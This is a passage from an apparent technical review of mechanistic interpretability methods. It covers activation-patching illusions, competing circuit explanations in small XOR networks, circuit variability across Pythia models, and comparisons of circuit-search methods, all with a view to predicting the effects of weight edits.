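An edit replaces a component's output with something different from what an ablation substitutes, so a forecast based on one kind of ablation may get the size or even the direction of the edit's effect wrong. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the LayerNorm factor fixed during the ablation. Researchers can also check whether the norm of the residual stream stays within its usual range after the intervention, and repeat the test with a second replacement for the component's output. If the two replacements give very different results, there is little reason to expect a weight edit to match either.

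### A patch that opens an unused route

Patching in values from a real prompt can also mislead, particularly when the patch changes only one direction of an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the predicted answer through a part of the model that plays no role in the task.

To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher replaces the target activation's component along $v$ with the source's:

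$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{target}}\big)\,v$$

In an invented example, an MLP layer has two neurons, with activations (1, 0) for Tokyo and (−1, 0) for Paris. The layer's output matrix gives zero weight to the first neuron, while a positive activation of the second makes the answer "Japan" more likely. Since the second neuron is at zero for both cities, the layer contributes nothing to either answer, and other parts of the model must determine the country.

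Now suppose that gradient descent, looking for a direction that changes the answer, finds $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. Tokyo's component along $v$ is $1/\sqrt2$ and Paris's is $-1/\sqrt2$. Patching from Tokyo into Paris gives

$$(-1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,1)$$

After the patch, the layer pushes the model's answer for Paris towards Japan, as predicted, although the layer normally has no influence on the country. The patched direction combines two neurons. One distinguishes the cities but doesn't affect the output, while the other can change the output but normally responds the same way to both cities. Patching along this direction uses the difference in the first neuron to activate the second, which changes the answer.

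Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small on sentences in which John gives a drink to Mary. They fitted a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such misleading directions to be common in MLP layers between two components that pass information to each other. They don't reject fitting directions altogether, because they also found one in the residual stream, on the same task, that passed further checks.

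The result matters for weight edits because a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit. In the example, changing the output weights from (0, 1) to (−1, 1) would permanently push Paris towards Japan, as the researcher predicted. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not found them. But the new weights also change Tokyo's output from 0 to −1, which pushes Tokyo away from Japan when it should have stayed the same.

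Wu and colleagues, who had fitted the rotation for Alpaca, replied in 2024 that some sound explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. Suppose the activations in the example were instead (1, 1) for Tokyo and (−1, −1) for Paris. The layer's output would then distinguish the two countries, and $v$ would be a reasonable description of how, even though the first neuron would still have no effect on the output. So a direction isn't necessarily spurious just because part of it has no effect on the output.

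When the whole activation is patched, replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) in the original example leaves the output at zero, while replacing (−1, −1) with (1, 1) in the variation changes it from −1 to 1. If patching a direction changes the output but patching the whole layer does not, the direction is therefore suspect. This isn't conclusive, because the layer could contain two genuine signals that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider that unlikely because many layers would need to contain such a pair.

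### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even when every patch is sound, the evidence may support several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

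The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone. Many did so perfectly, and the neurons in each had several valid interpretations. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched their variables. Each algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in more than one part of the network. The researchers tested groups of neurons directly, so the ambiguity doesn't come from an overly flexible map between neurons and variables.

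The right edit can depend on which algorithm describes the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". To make the network compute "A or B" instead, an editor working from the first description would remove the "not both" step. The second description has no such step, so it calls for a different edit.

Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. That seems right for forecasting edits, but it means a perfect score on interchange interventions isn't enough. The researcher also has to find and test an intervention for which the competing explanations predict different answers.

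### One mechanism or several

A toy network with six hidden neurons may not be representative of language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for the same ambiguity in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and reached a more reassuring conclusion. In each model, the researchers ran the ACDC search three times for each of four word-frequency groups and a mixed group, which gave 75 circuits in total for the copying task.

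Nearly all the variation between circuits in Pythia-1.4B came from the search itself, although it seemed at first to depend on word frequency. Two circuits from the same frequency group shared on average only 39% of their combined connections, compared with 37% for circuits from different groups. The circuits were also interchangeable in use. A circuit kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy when tested on data from another run with the same frequency group, and connections found for only one group helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as they helped that group.

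A test that can't detect differences would also have found no difference, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules that depended on different components. On that task, the same procedure detected that the circuits did different things.

These results suggest that a search returns one sample from a large set of equivalent circuits. Removing a whole circuit still destroyed the behaviour, with accuracy falling to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits. The effect of editing only part of a circuit is less certain, because some of its connections have substitutes elsewhere. Connections found for at least three of the five groups were enough to restore nearly all the accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore recommends repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and those connections are also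 the better candidates for an edit.

Repeated searches would also help check Lei and colleagues' Circuit-Interference Law. If two searches for the same reasoning pattern found circuits almost as far apart as the circuits for different patterns, the distance would mostly reflect noise. Their distance measure weights connections by importance, which may make it more stable than a count of shared connections, and repeated searches would test this.

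The inputs used to find a circuit can also limit where it applies. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with less common words were 92% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on less common ones, probably because the first kind of circuit was larger. On a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, the difference went the other way in four of the five models, so using rare words isn't a general solution. Testing the circuit on each kind of input the forecast covers is safer.

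### Tests of published circuits and search methods

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites two 2024 studies, by Shi and colleagues and by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, as evidence that many published circuits don't meet the usual definition because they fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. The second study found that the well-known circuit for sentences about John and Mary fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. An average score can hide such failures, and predictions for those inputs would rely on a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour.

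Some high scores also come from a lenient test. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. When the Pythia researchers tested their core of shared connections this way, its accuracy in the 1.4-billion-parameter model was 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections. An editor who changed only the selected connections would be relying on a circuit that can't do most of the task alone.

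The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits on a common set of tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edge attribution patching with averaged gradients had the best average result on the benchmark. Other gradient-based methods were competitive. This agrees with Syed and colleagues' earlier finding that attribution patching recovered known circuits better than ACDC did.

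On the copying task, however, the ranking was reversed. The table shows the accuracy of circuits with the same number of connections.

| Model | ACDC | Edge attribution with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 15% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 9% |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 2% |

In the four larger models, attribution needed two to five times as many connections to reach 49% to 60%. This is probably because attribution ranks connections separately, which can leave pieces that don't join up, whereas ACDC tests the remaining circuit at every step. Whether a method's circuit works on the task in question therefore matters more for a forecast than the method's average rank on a benchmark.

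It also helps to run the whole procedure on a case where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The standard analysis made so many comparisons that some gave positive results by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

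One recommendation is to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. For a circuit, one alternative is a random set of connections of the same size, and all 75 Pythia circuits did better than each of the 100 random sets used for comparison. That rules out luck, but finding out whether another circuit works equally well requires a second search.
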